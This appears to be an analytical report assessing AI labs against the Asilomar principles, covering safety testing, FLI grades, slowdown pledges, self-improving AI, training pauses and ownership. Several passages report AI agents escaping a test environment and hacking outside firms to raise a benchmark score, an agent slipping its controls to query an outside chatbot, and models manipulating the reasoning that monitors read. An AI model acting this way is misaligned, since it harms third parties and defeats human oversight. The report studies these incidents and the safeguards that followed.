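Journalists have documented several apparent cases of cutting corners on safety. In July 2024, for example, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had compressed GPT-4o's safety tests into one week to meet a launch date, and that staff had planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe. A spokesperson acknowledged that the launch had been stressful but denied that OpenAI had cut corners.

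In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving some testers only days to examine new models, compared with six months for GPT-4. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it. That is plausible, and shorter tests aren't necessarily worse, but automated tests mainly find the problems their designers thought of.

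In other cases, companies released a model without the safety report that usually accompanies it, called a model card or system card. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google said that the first release had been experimental and that it was keeping its commitments. OpenAI published no system card for GPT-4.1, saying that it wasn't a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its model card about six weeks later. Safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised the delay.

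Testing before release also misses an earlier danger, because staff may use a model widely inside the company before anyone outside has examined it. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside testers finished only after a period of broad internal use. It was the only company to disclose this timing, so its competitors may be no better.

### Grades from the Future of Life Institute

FLI published the latest edition of its index in July 2026. FLI staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, from public documents and a 35-question survey, and sorted it into 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A to F, each in the areas they knew best. They used fixed descriptions rather than comparing the companies with each other, and decided how much weight to give each indicator. FLI averaged their grades for each area, then averaged the areas.

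| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | D− |
| Current harms | B− | C | C | F |
| Safety frameworks | B− | C+ | C | D |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D | F |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C− | F |
| Information sharing | B+ | B− | B− | D |
| Overall | C+ | C | C | F |
| Score out of 4.3 | 2.66 | 2.28 | 2.01 | 0.65 |

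OpenAI's overall grade is borderline, and FLI printed it as C+ in one passage. xAI had received a D six months earlier. The reviewers found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team, and criticised it because people had used Grok to produce sexual images of children and fake nudes. For the first time, xAI also failed to answer the survey. FLI did not grade Safe Superintelligence, which has not released a model.

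The index is an imperfect test of principle 5. FLI, which campaigns for stricter rules on these companies, chose the reviewers, including Russell, who had drafted the 2015 letter. It couldn't verify the companies' reports about themselves, so a company that does careful work in private will score badly. The reviewers' individual grades are confidential, so readers can't see how much they disagreed. But the gap between xAI and the other two is too large and too consistent for these problems to explain, and the changes to the frameworks are public.

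### The calls to slow down in 2026

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Altman called the incident the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause training its models, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He later said on a podcast that developers might have to pace their work to give society time to prepare.

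A week after OpenAI's announcement, employees of the leading companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), that now has 1,386 signatures. They warned that automating AI research might speed up progress so much that no one could understand or control the results, and that competition discouraged companies and countries from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Sutskever signed, and commented that people must build these tools before they need them. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement as companies.

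The signers asked for the means to slow down but did not call for a slowdown itself, so a company could endorse the full text and continue at full speed until the tools existed. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) summarised the complaints that followed, including that the industry was asking Washington to stop work it could in theory stop itself.

On 12 September, Amodei went further, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that developers "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models so that work on preventing risks could keep up. Murphy (2026) reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* that Altman and Musk backed him the same day. Axios later reported that Hassabis had also backed the call.

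Altman gave the most specific answer. In a reply quoted in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026), he agreed on the need to pace the frontier and said that OpenAI would match Amodei's commitment to let independent evaluators work inside the company with "employee-like access". He gave no start date and did not say how much OpenAI would slow down. The Indian newspaper Mathrubhumi (2026) reported that he and Musk were both promoting new releases days after endorsing the slowdown, and called this a U-turn in its Malayalam headline.

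That is a little harsh, because Amodei had written that progress would "still seem fast" under his plan, and developers had probably done most of the work on those models before September. A better test is whether a company takes extra time over its next models and spends it on safety. Outsiders can't apply that test unless the company publishes its plans.

Musk's endorsement of a slowdown fits his record badly. In August, SpaceX had completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor, which makes software for programmers. He told Cursor's staff that xAI had "fallen behind" and that they were his way of catching up, according to a report by The Information described in *Not ‘Used to Losing’* (Pearl, 2026). He then promoted the new Grok 4.8. As in 2023, he backed a slowdown when his own company was behind and the leading companies had more to lose from one than he did.

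Hassabis stepped down as head of Google DeepMind in August and no longer ran a laboratory when Amodei published his essay. While still in charge, he had said he would support a pause and had proposed his standards body for checking new models. But the framework DeepMind published under him in April contained no promise to pause. FLI's reviewers saw a similar gap between his public statements and Google's lobbying, and called the company "largely uncooperative on policy". He may have lost the argument inside Google, but no public evidence shows whether he did.

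The Future of Life Institute reviewed the companies' statements up to June and found that they would accept a pause only if well-resourced developers in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time on terms that everyone could verify. The companies hadn't specified what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

### OpenAI's promise of 20%

Principle 2 does not specify an amount, but in July 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a new safety team. The team's goal was to work out, within four years, how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Sutskever led it with Jan Leike, who had moved from DeepMind. This was a serious offer because computing power is the main cost of building advanced AI.

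The pledge was also smaller than it sounded. If OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023, the team would get 20 units over four years. If OpenAI's total grew to 1,000 units by 2027, those 20 units would be 2% of it.

In May 2024 Fortune reported, based on interviews with about half a dozen people, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power and never given it anything close to the promised 20%. According to the report, nobody had made clear whether the promise meant an equal share each year or a large amount at the end. OpenAI could therefore have argued that most of the computing power was still to come, but it dissolved the team that month, after Sutskever and Leike resigned. Leike wrote that the team had been "struggling for compute" and that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products".

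In August 2024, after US senators had asked about the promise, Altman wrote that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety work across the whole company. He presented this as the same promise, but the original was for a team meant to study a problem that no customer was paying to solve. Safety work across the company can include the filters that stop ChatGPT from helping criminals, which OpenAI needs anyway to sell its product. There seems to be no public account of how much computing power went to either purpose.

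OpenAI complied with principle 2 throughout, because it funded some of the research the principle covers and the principle sets no minimum amount. OpenAI's own promise was much more demanding, and the available evidence suggests the company broke it within a year.

### What the companies spend on safety now

None of the four laboratories publishes its total spending on safety research, but the figures FLI collected for its 2026 index give a partial picture.

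| | Safety papers, 2023 to May 2026 | Known funding for outside researchers | Number of safety researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 28 | $7.5 million to a fund set up by the UK government's AI Security Institute | Not disclosed |
| Google DeepMind | 40 | $5 million to $15 million a year, according to a third party's listing | Not disclosed |
| xAI | 0 | None found | Not disclosed |

The two larger laboratories, OpenAI and DeepMind, published fewer safety papers in 2025 than in 2024, even as their businesses grew. OpenAI went from 12 to nine, and DeepMind from 11 to nine. Paper counts are a crude measure of safety spending, because some papers require far more computing power than others and some safety research is never published.

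The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, has promised the largest sum: $25 billion for curing diseases and for "AI resilience", which includes independent testing and safety research. In March 2026 it said it would spend at least $1 billion within a year. It has not said how it will divide the money. If a tenth of the first billion went to resilience, that would be $100 million, ten times what Musk promised FLI in 2015.

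xAI comes closest to failing principle 2 outright. SpaceX paid 6,000 times as much for Cursor as Musk had pledged for safety research in 2015, and FLI found no xAI programme to fund safety work outside the company. Musk could point to the FLI grants as his contribution, but the last of them went out five years before he founded xAI, so they can hardly accompany his investment in it.

Safe Superintelligence had raised about $3 billion by April 2025. It describes safe superintelligence as its only product, so by its own account nearly all its spending satisfies principle 2. But it has published no safety framework and almost nothing about its research, so outsiders can't tell what share of the money goes into making its systems safe rather than more capable.

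### Can a company slow down alone?

The companies defend their conduct with two arguments. The first is that a careful developer can influence the others only if it is at the front of the field. Amodei called this a "race to the top" in his September essay, arguing that if a company shows it can be careful and still succeed commercially, others will compete with it on safety. There is some evidence for this. Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, OpenAI and DeepMind followed within eight months, and the Seoul commitments then made such documents normal.

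The other argument is that a company that stops alone gives the lead to someone less careful, or to an authoritarian government. Axios compared the laboratories' position to the prisoner's dilemma, a standard problem in game theory. Suppose two laboratories each decide whether to test a model fully or rush it out. If both test, each gets a benefit of 3, and if both rush, each gets 2. If only one rushes, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. Each laboratory gains one point by rushing, whatever its rival does, so both rush and get 2 instead of the 3 they would have got if both had tested.

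The critics reply that this is a reason to cooperate, as the signatories endorsed in 2017. Real laboratories are also better placed to do so than the two in the example, because they meet the same rivals with every new model, can see much of what the others release, and can refuse to cooperate next time with anyone who cheats. FLI's reviewers argued that if every company relaxes its rules whenever a competitor does, the result is a race to the bottom. Companies can copy a rival's caution as well as its relaxed rules. When Anthropic dropped its own promise to pause unilaterally in 2026, one reviewer judged that it had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

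Russell made the strongest criticism, telling the Future of Life Institute that companies were now planning to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". This overstates the case against OpenAI, which promised that any adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It is more accurate for xAI, where nobody outside the company can say who would stop an unsafe release.

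The companies have a strong defence for not taking a long pause, because a laboratory that stopped for a year would probably lose its best staff and most of its influence, and its rivals might not be any more careful. Their defence is much weaker for the smaller failures, which principle 5 describes most directly. xAI would have lost about six weeks by holding Grok 4 back until its model card was ready, and Google would have lost about three by doing the same with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Either company could also have avoided the delay by starting its model card earlier.

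## Self-improving AI and the promise of benefit to all

When FLI released the Asilomar principles in 2017, no AI system could do AI research, and the last two principles concerned machines that might never exist. Principle 22 requires "strict safety and control measures" for AI that could rapidly improve or copy itself. Under principle 23, people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity. By 2026, AI agents were doing much of the routine work of building new models at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and the heads of research at both companies spoke of recursive self-improvement as already under way or close.

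### Does principle 22 cover AI that writes a laboratory's code?

As worded on the Future of Life Institute's page, the principle applies to systems "designed to recursively self-improve or self-replicate" in a way that could rapidly increase their quality or quantity. An ordinary coding assistant doesn't obviously fit this description. Its makers designed it to write software for customers, and much of the code it writes inside an AI lab has nothing to do with training models. Even when it works on its own successor, a person usually decides what to try and whether the result is good enough.

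Even if AI writes most of the code, progress may not be rapid, either. Suppose a new model takes 100 days to develop, with 40 spent on programming and 60 on running experiments and deciding what to do next. If AI makes the programming ten times faster, development takes 60 + 4 = 64 days, which is about 1.6 times as fast. Instant programming would raise the speedup only to about 1.7 times. The gains become large once AI also shortens the other 60 days, for example by choosing better experiments so that researchers need fewer of them.

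AI that writes most of a laboratory's code therefore probably falls outside the principle while people direct the work. But the drafters wrote "could lead to", so precautions are due before rapid gains appear, and what a system is "designed to" do depends partly on its developer's aim. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in *An Alien Mind* that "we focus OpenAI research towards RSI" (recursive self-improvement). He saw no other way to stay at the front of the field, but he didn't think greatly speeding up AI research was the right choice for researchers collectively. A research programme with that goal seems clearly to fall under principle 22, even if today's coding tools don't.

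The word "quantity" in principle 22 may turn out to matter as much as "quality". In June 2026 Legg, his former supervisor Marcus Hutter and colleagues published *From AGI to ASI* (artificial superintelligence), a 57-page paper described in 新智元's *谷歌官宣3万字路线图* (2026). They argued that superintelligence could come from numbers alone, even if no single system surpassed a person. If a company ran 1,000 copies of a human-level system and multiplied them by ten every year, after five years it would have 100 million, able to share what they learned and to think much faster than people. The drafters of principle 22 can hardly have meant to exclude this route, because the danger is the same whoever starts the copies, but a literal reader could exclude it because the system isn't copying itself.

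### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported

In September 2026, OpenAI published unusually detailed figures on its researchers' use of AI agents. By mid-August, its research staff were using 3.1 "agent-workdays" for every day a person worked, according to Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*. The typical researcher spent over $600 a day on computing for agents, and the heaviest users spent over $7,000. OpenAI also said it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. By March 2028, it hopes to have an automated researcher that would choose its own questions.

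The first figure measures agents' effort, although Kahn took it to mean that they produced three days of research output for each human day. Three days of agents' effort may be worth much less than three days of a good researcher's. People also still provided most of the direction. More than half of the tasks that agents successfully completed in four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and researchers seldom handed over high-level planning. In terms of the 100-day example, OpenAI had automated much of the programming and some of the experiments, but little of the decision-making.

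In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt. AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company attributed its newest model's strong results to more computing power and investment. At the end of November, however, its new head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave recursive self-improvement as a reason for Gemini's recovery, according to DeepTech深科技's *Gemini为什么突然又行了？* (2026).

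The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless Kavukcuoglu used the term loosely, to mean any use of AI in building AI. He also had a reason to sound confident, because the research firm SemiAnalysis had written in August that DeepMind was no longer a frontier laboratory. He told the Financial Times that leading in AI was the company's highest priority. The October report is the better evidence because it was more specific and gave figures. But if he meant what he said literally, DeepMind has begun to do what principle 22 describes.

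### The companies' own thresholds

Both companies have written rules more specific than the principle. In the April 2025 version of its safety framework, OpenAI set two levels for self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches "Critical" if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it lets the company produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustain that pace for several months.

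To meet the fivefold test, the whole job in the 100-day example would have to take 20 days, which no improvement in programming alone could achieve. A company could double or triple its speed and still remain below "Critical", where the strongest protections start. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a High rating restricts the release of a model, while a Critical rating also requires safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. For self-improvement, OpenAI added that it would halt development at the Critical level until it had worked out what safeguards would be adequate.

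DeepMind's September 2025 framework has a similar pair of levels. A model reaches the first if people have used it to speed up AI progress substantially compared with historical rates, and the second if it could fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost. The company would recognise the first level only after the speed-up had happened. Principle 22, which DeepMind's founders signed, is stricter on this point because its phrase "could lead to" covers improvement that has not happened yet.

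xAI's August 2025 framework dealt with misuse and loss of control but had no threshold for automating AI research.

### The training pauses of August and September 2026

OpenAI has stopped training twice since its agents broke out of a test environment in July 2026. On 18 August, it described the first pause in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It suspended reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, while staff strengthened the barriers around its research systems and extended its monitoring. After that, its largest planned training run stayed on hold, but smaller runs continued.

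The company's reasons were the July break-out and early signs that its next model, Astra, had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. It had not found that any model had crossed its threshold for self-improvement, but the precautions are the kind that principle 22 calls for. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered. It also acknowledged that before July it had not monitored every training run in which models used tools. By early September it had begun to release Astra.

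OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November and summarised in 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), describes the September pause. On 20 September an agent in training found a gap in the controls around it and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitors noticed within 15 minutes, and a member of staff began checking three minutes later, but stopping the work took two and a half hours. In August OpenAI had said that for the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity if they couldn't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. If this alert was in that class, staff missed the target by about two hours.

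OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. During the pause it also delayed the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent at finishing tasks but which OpenAI's head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026)). Since then it has trained its frontier models without live internet access, and a central control can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. Work also now stops automatically if monitors detect a model reaching the internet. This is probably the more useful change, because most of the delay in September seems to have come before anyone gave the order.

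### Are these measures strict?

The new rules for models in training are strict. OpenAI has accepted that it can't yet rely on a model's good behaviour at that stage, so it relies on containment and monitoring. Once employees start using a model for their daily work, it can reach the internet, the company's messages and its source code, and OpenAI depends more on the model's training and on monitoring than on containment. *Managing frontier AI risk* calls this a major change in the danger.

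In this second stage, a model also does the most to help build its successor, the activity principle 22 covers. A safety review has to come first, and OpenAI monitors all such use of its frontier models. But Pachocki had warned in September that the company's main monitoring method, reading a model's written reasoning, was becoming less reliable. Models were getting better at manipulating that reasoning and could do more without writing out their reasoning. The protection is therefore weakening at the stage where OpenAI needs it most, and the company is looking for ways to supplement it.

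OpenAI also decides for itself when to stop and restart training. Its leaders can reject the advice of its internal safety group, subject to oversight by a committee of the non-profit's board. In late September, three days before training resumed, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It described full safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments like those in aviation, as something to work towards.

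OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from 16 November, names four organisations, including the evaluator METR, that have begun to examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. They can find faults but apparently can't stop a training run. Google DeepMind hasn't announced a comparable pause. It may have had no comparable incident, or it may have disclosed less.

### Who controls the signatories' companies

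Principle 23 does not prohibit private ownership, but ownership determines who gets the profits and who makes the decisions if serving humanity turns out to be expensive.

| Company | Signatories | Form | Who has the last word |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Altman | Public benefit corporation | The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that appoints the directors |
| Google DeepMind | Hassabis, Legg | Part of Google | Alphabet, where Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold about half the votes |
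| xAI | Musk | Part of SpaceX | Musk |
| Safe Superintelligence | Sutskever | Private company | Not disclosed; Sutskever is chief executive |

OpenAI has made the most explicit promises. In its 2018 charter, it wrote that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity" and that it would avoid uses of AGI that "unduly concentrate power". It also promised to stop competing with a careful, well-intentioned rival that came close to AGI first, and to help it instead. There is no sign that OpenAI has applied this clause.

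The charter's main safeguard was the non-profit board, which controlled the business. In November 2023 that board, which included Sutskever, used its legal power to dismiss Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, investors pressed for his return, and he returned within five days with a mostly new board.

### OpenAI's restructuring in numbers

In 2019 OpenAI limited what investors could earn, at first to 100 times their money, with anything above the limit going to the non-profit. In October 2025 it removed the limits and restructured the business as a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The OpenAI Foundation received about 26% of the shares, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors the rest.

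Which arrangement is better for the public depends on how much money OpenAI makes. Suppose the old limits had allowed investors a total of $1 trillion. If the business paid out $10 trillion, the non-profit would have received $9 trillion under the old rules but gets $2.6 trillion with a 26% share. If it paid out only $1 trillion, the non-profit might have received nothing under the old rules and now gets $260 billion. On these figures, the new rules give the non-profit more only if the total payout stays below about $1.35 trillion. The figures ignore later dilution and the extra shares that the Foundation can receive if OpenAI's value rises more than tenfold over 15 years. The old rules were designed for the case that principle 23 addresses, in which somebody builds superintelligence and it produces enormous wealth.

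OpenAI argued that it needed ordinary shares to raise the money for AGI, and that the change would make the Foundation one of the richest charities in the world while leaving it in control. The attorneys general of Delaware and California let the plan proceed after obtaining conditions. Directors must consider only the mission when deciding on safety and security, and the Foundation's safety committee can block a release. These are real powers, but the two boards started with nearly the same members, who would have to overrule themselves. OpenAI also says that governments should have a larger role, and its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asked them to act urgently.

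### DeepMind, xAI and Safe Superintelligence

Google DeepMind's stated aim is to "build AI responsibly to benefit humanity". Its best evidence is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. The company put more than 200 million predictions online for any scientist to use for free. Hassabis has long argued that Google's money and computers let him do such science sooner than he could have alone. But Google chose to release the predictions, and nothing in its structure requires it to do the same with future work. DeepMind's founders saw this problem and negotiated for years for a more independent legal form, because they thought no single company should control AGI. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had ended the talks.

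Musk registered xAI in 2023 as a public benefit corporation, but CNBC later found that it had given up that status by May 2024. xAI merged with his social network X in 2025, and SpaceX bought the combined company in February 2026. Musk has defended xAI mainly by arguing that an AI built to be as curious as possible would want to preserve humanity, because a universe with people in it is more interesting than one without. This is a weak guarantee, because scientists preserve some of the things they find interesting and dissect others. He can also argue that another strong competitor keeps Google and OpenAI from dominating. He warned against such concentrated power at Asilomar, but he alone controls his own company.

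Sutskever argues that Safe Superintelligence serves the principle by making superintelligence its only product. When he and his co-founders launched the company in 2024, they wrote that its business model would protect safety work from short-term commercial pressure. That removes a temptation to put sales before safety, but it also means customers can't discover faults, since they have never used the product. In November 2025, he said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that he now saw more value in showing people powerful AI gradually. The company still has investors who expect a return, including Alphabet, and it has not explained who would decide how to use a superintelligence if it built one.

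Principle 23 refers to all humanity, but none of the four companies gives the public outside its home country any formal say. Pachocki described the stakes when he warned that a few people with a large computer could do work that once took thousands of experts. OpenAI comes closest to meeting the principle, because its non-profit has legal duties that state officials can enforce, and Musk's company is furthest from it.

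### The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence

On 22 October 2025 FLI published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists widely agreed that it could be built safely and kept under control, and the public strongly supported going ahead. The main text is a single sentence. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. They included Hinton and Bengio, five Nobel laureates, the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, and the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon (Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025)). By mid-2026 FLI counted 134,015 signatures.

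None of the five Asilomar signatories is among the prominent names FLI published, and none seems to have said he signed. Russell signed, as did Nate Soares of MIRI, who had attended both conferences. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, Soares would have written a different text but didn't want small differences to get in the way. People had signed the 2017 principles for much the same reason.

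The statement reverses the burden of proof in principle 23. The principle lets a company build superintelligence if it means to benefit everyone, leaving critics to show that it doesn't, whereas the statement would bar anyone from building it until scientists and the public are satisfied. Russell therefore described the statement as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", but a demand for adequate safety measures, in a comment printed in The Daily Beast's *Godfathers of AI Warn Superintelligence Could Trigger Human Extinction*. His comparison fits the safety condition, since a drug company also has to prove its product safe before selling it, but a drug company doesn't need the public's approval.

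Some of the old vagueness remains, because the drafters didn't specify how many scientists make a broad consensus, how to measure public buy-in, or who would enforce the prohibition. If Legg and his colleagues are right that enough copies of a human-level system would qualify as superintelligence, a government would have to limit the number of copies as well as the ability of each one. To meet the safety condition, scientists may need to study systems close to superintelligence before they can agree that it is controllable, and somebody would have to build those systems.

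### How FLI moved from principles to a ban

In 2015 and 2017 FLI needed the agreement of AI researchers, many of whom worked for the companies. It asked first for research and then for good conduct, and its 90% threshold let a small minority block a principle. By March 2023 it had concluded that developers were not following the principles, and it asked them to pause for six months, but they did not. That October it turned to legislators, in a letter with the youth group Encode Justice that called for three American policies, including licences for AI developers. In February 2024 it appealed to world leaders, together with the Elders, a group of retired statesmen.

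Each request went to people with more power to compel the companies and less stake in their success. FLI had also become less dependent on the industry's goodwill. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave it digital coins worth hundreds of millions of dollars, far more than Musk ever had. FLI aimed the superintelligence statement at the general public and published it with a poll in which 64% of Americans thought superhuman AI should wait until it was proven safe, or never be built, and only 5% favoured fast development without regulation. The exact figures deserve some caution, because FLI commissioned the poll and few respondents are likely to have thought much about the subject before.

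The companies have moved partway in the same direction. In 2026 OpenAI promised to support international methods of deciding "when and how development should slow or stop". None of the four companies has accepted that development should stop first and resume only with permission.
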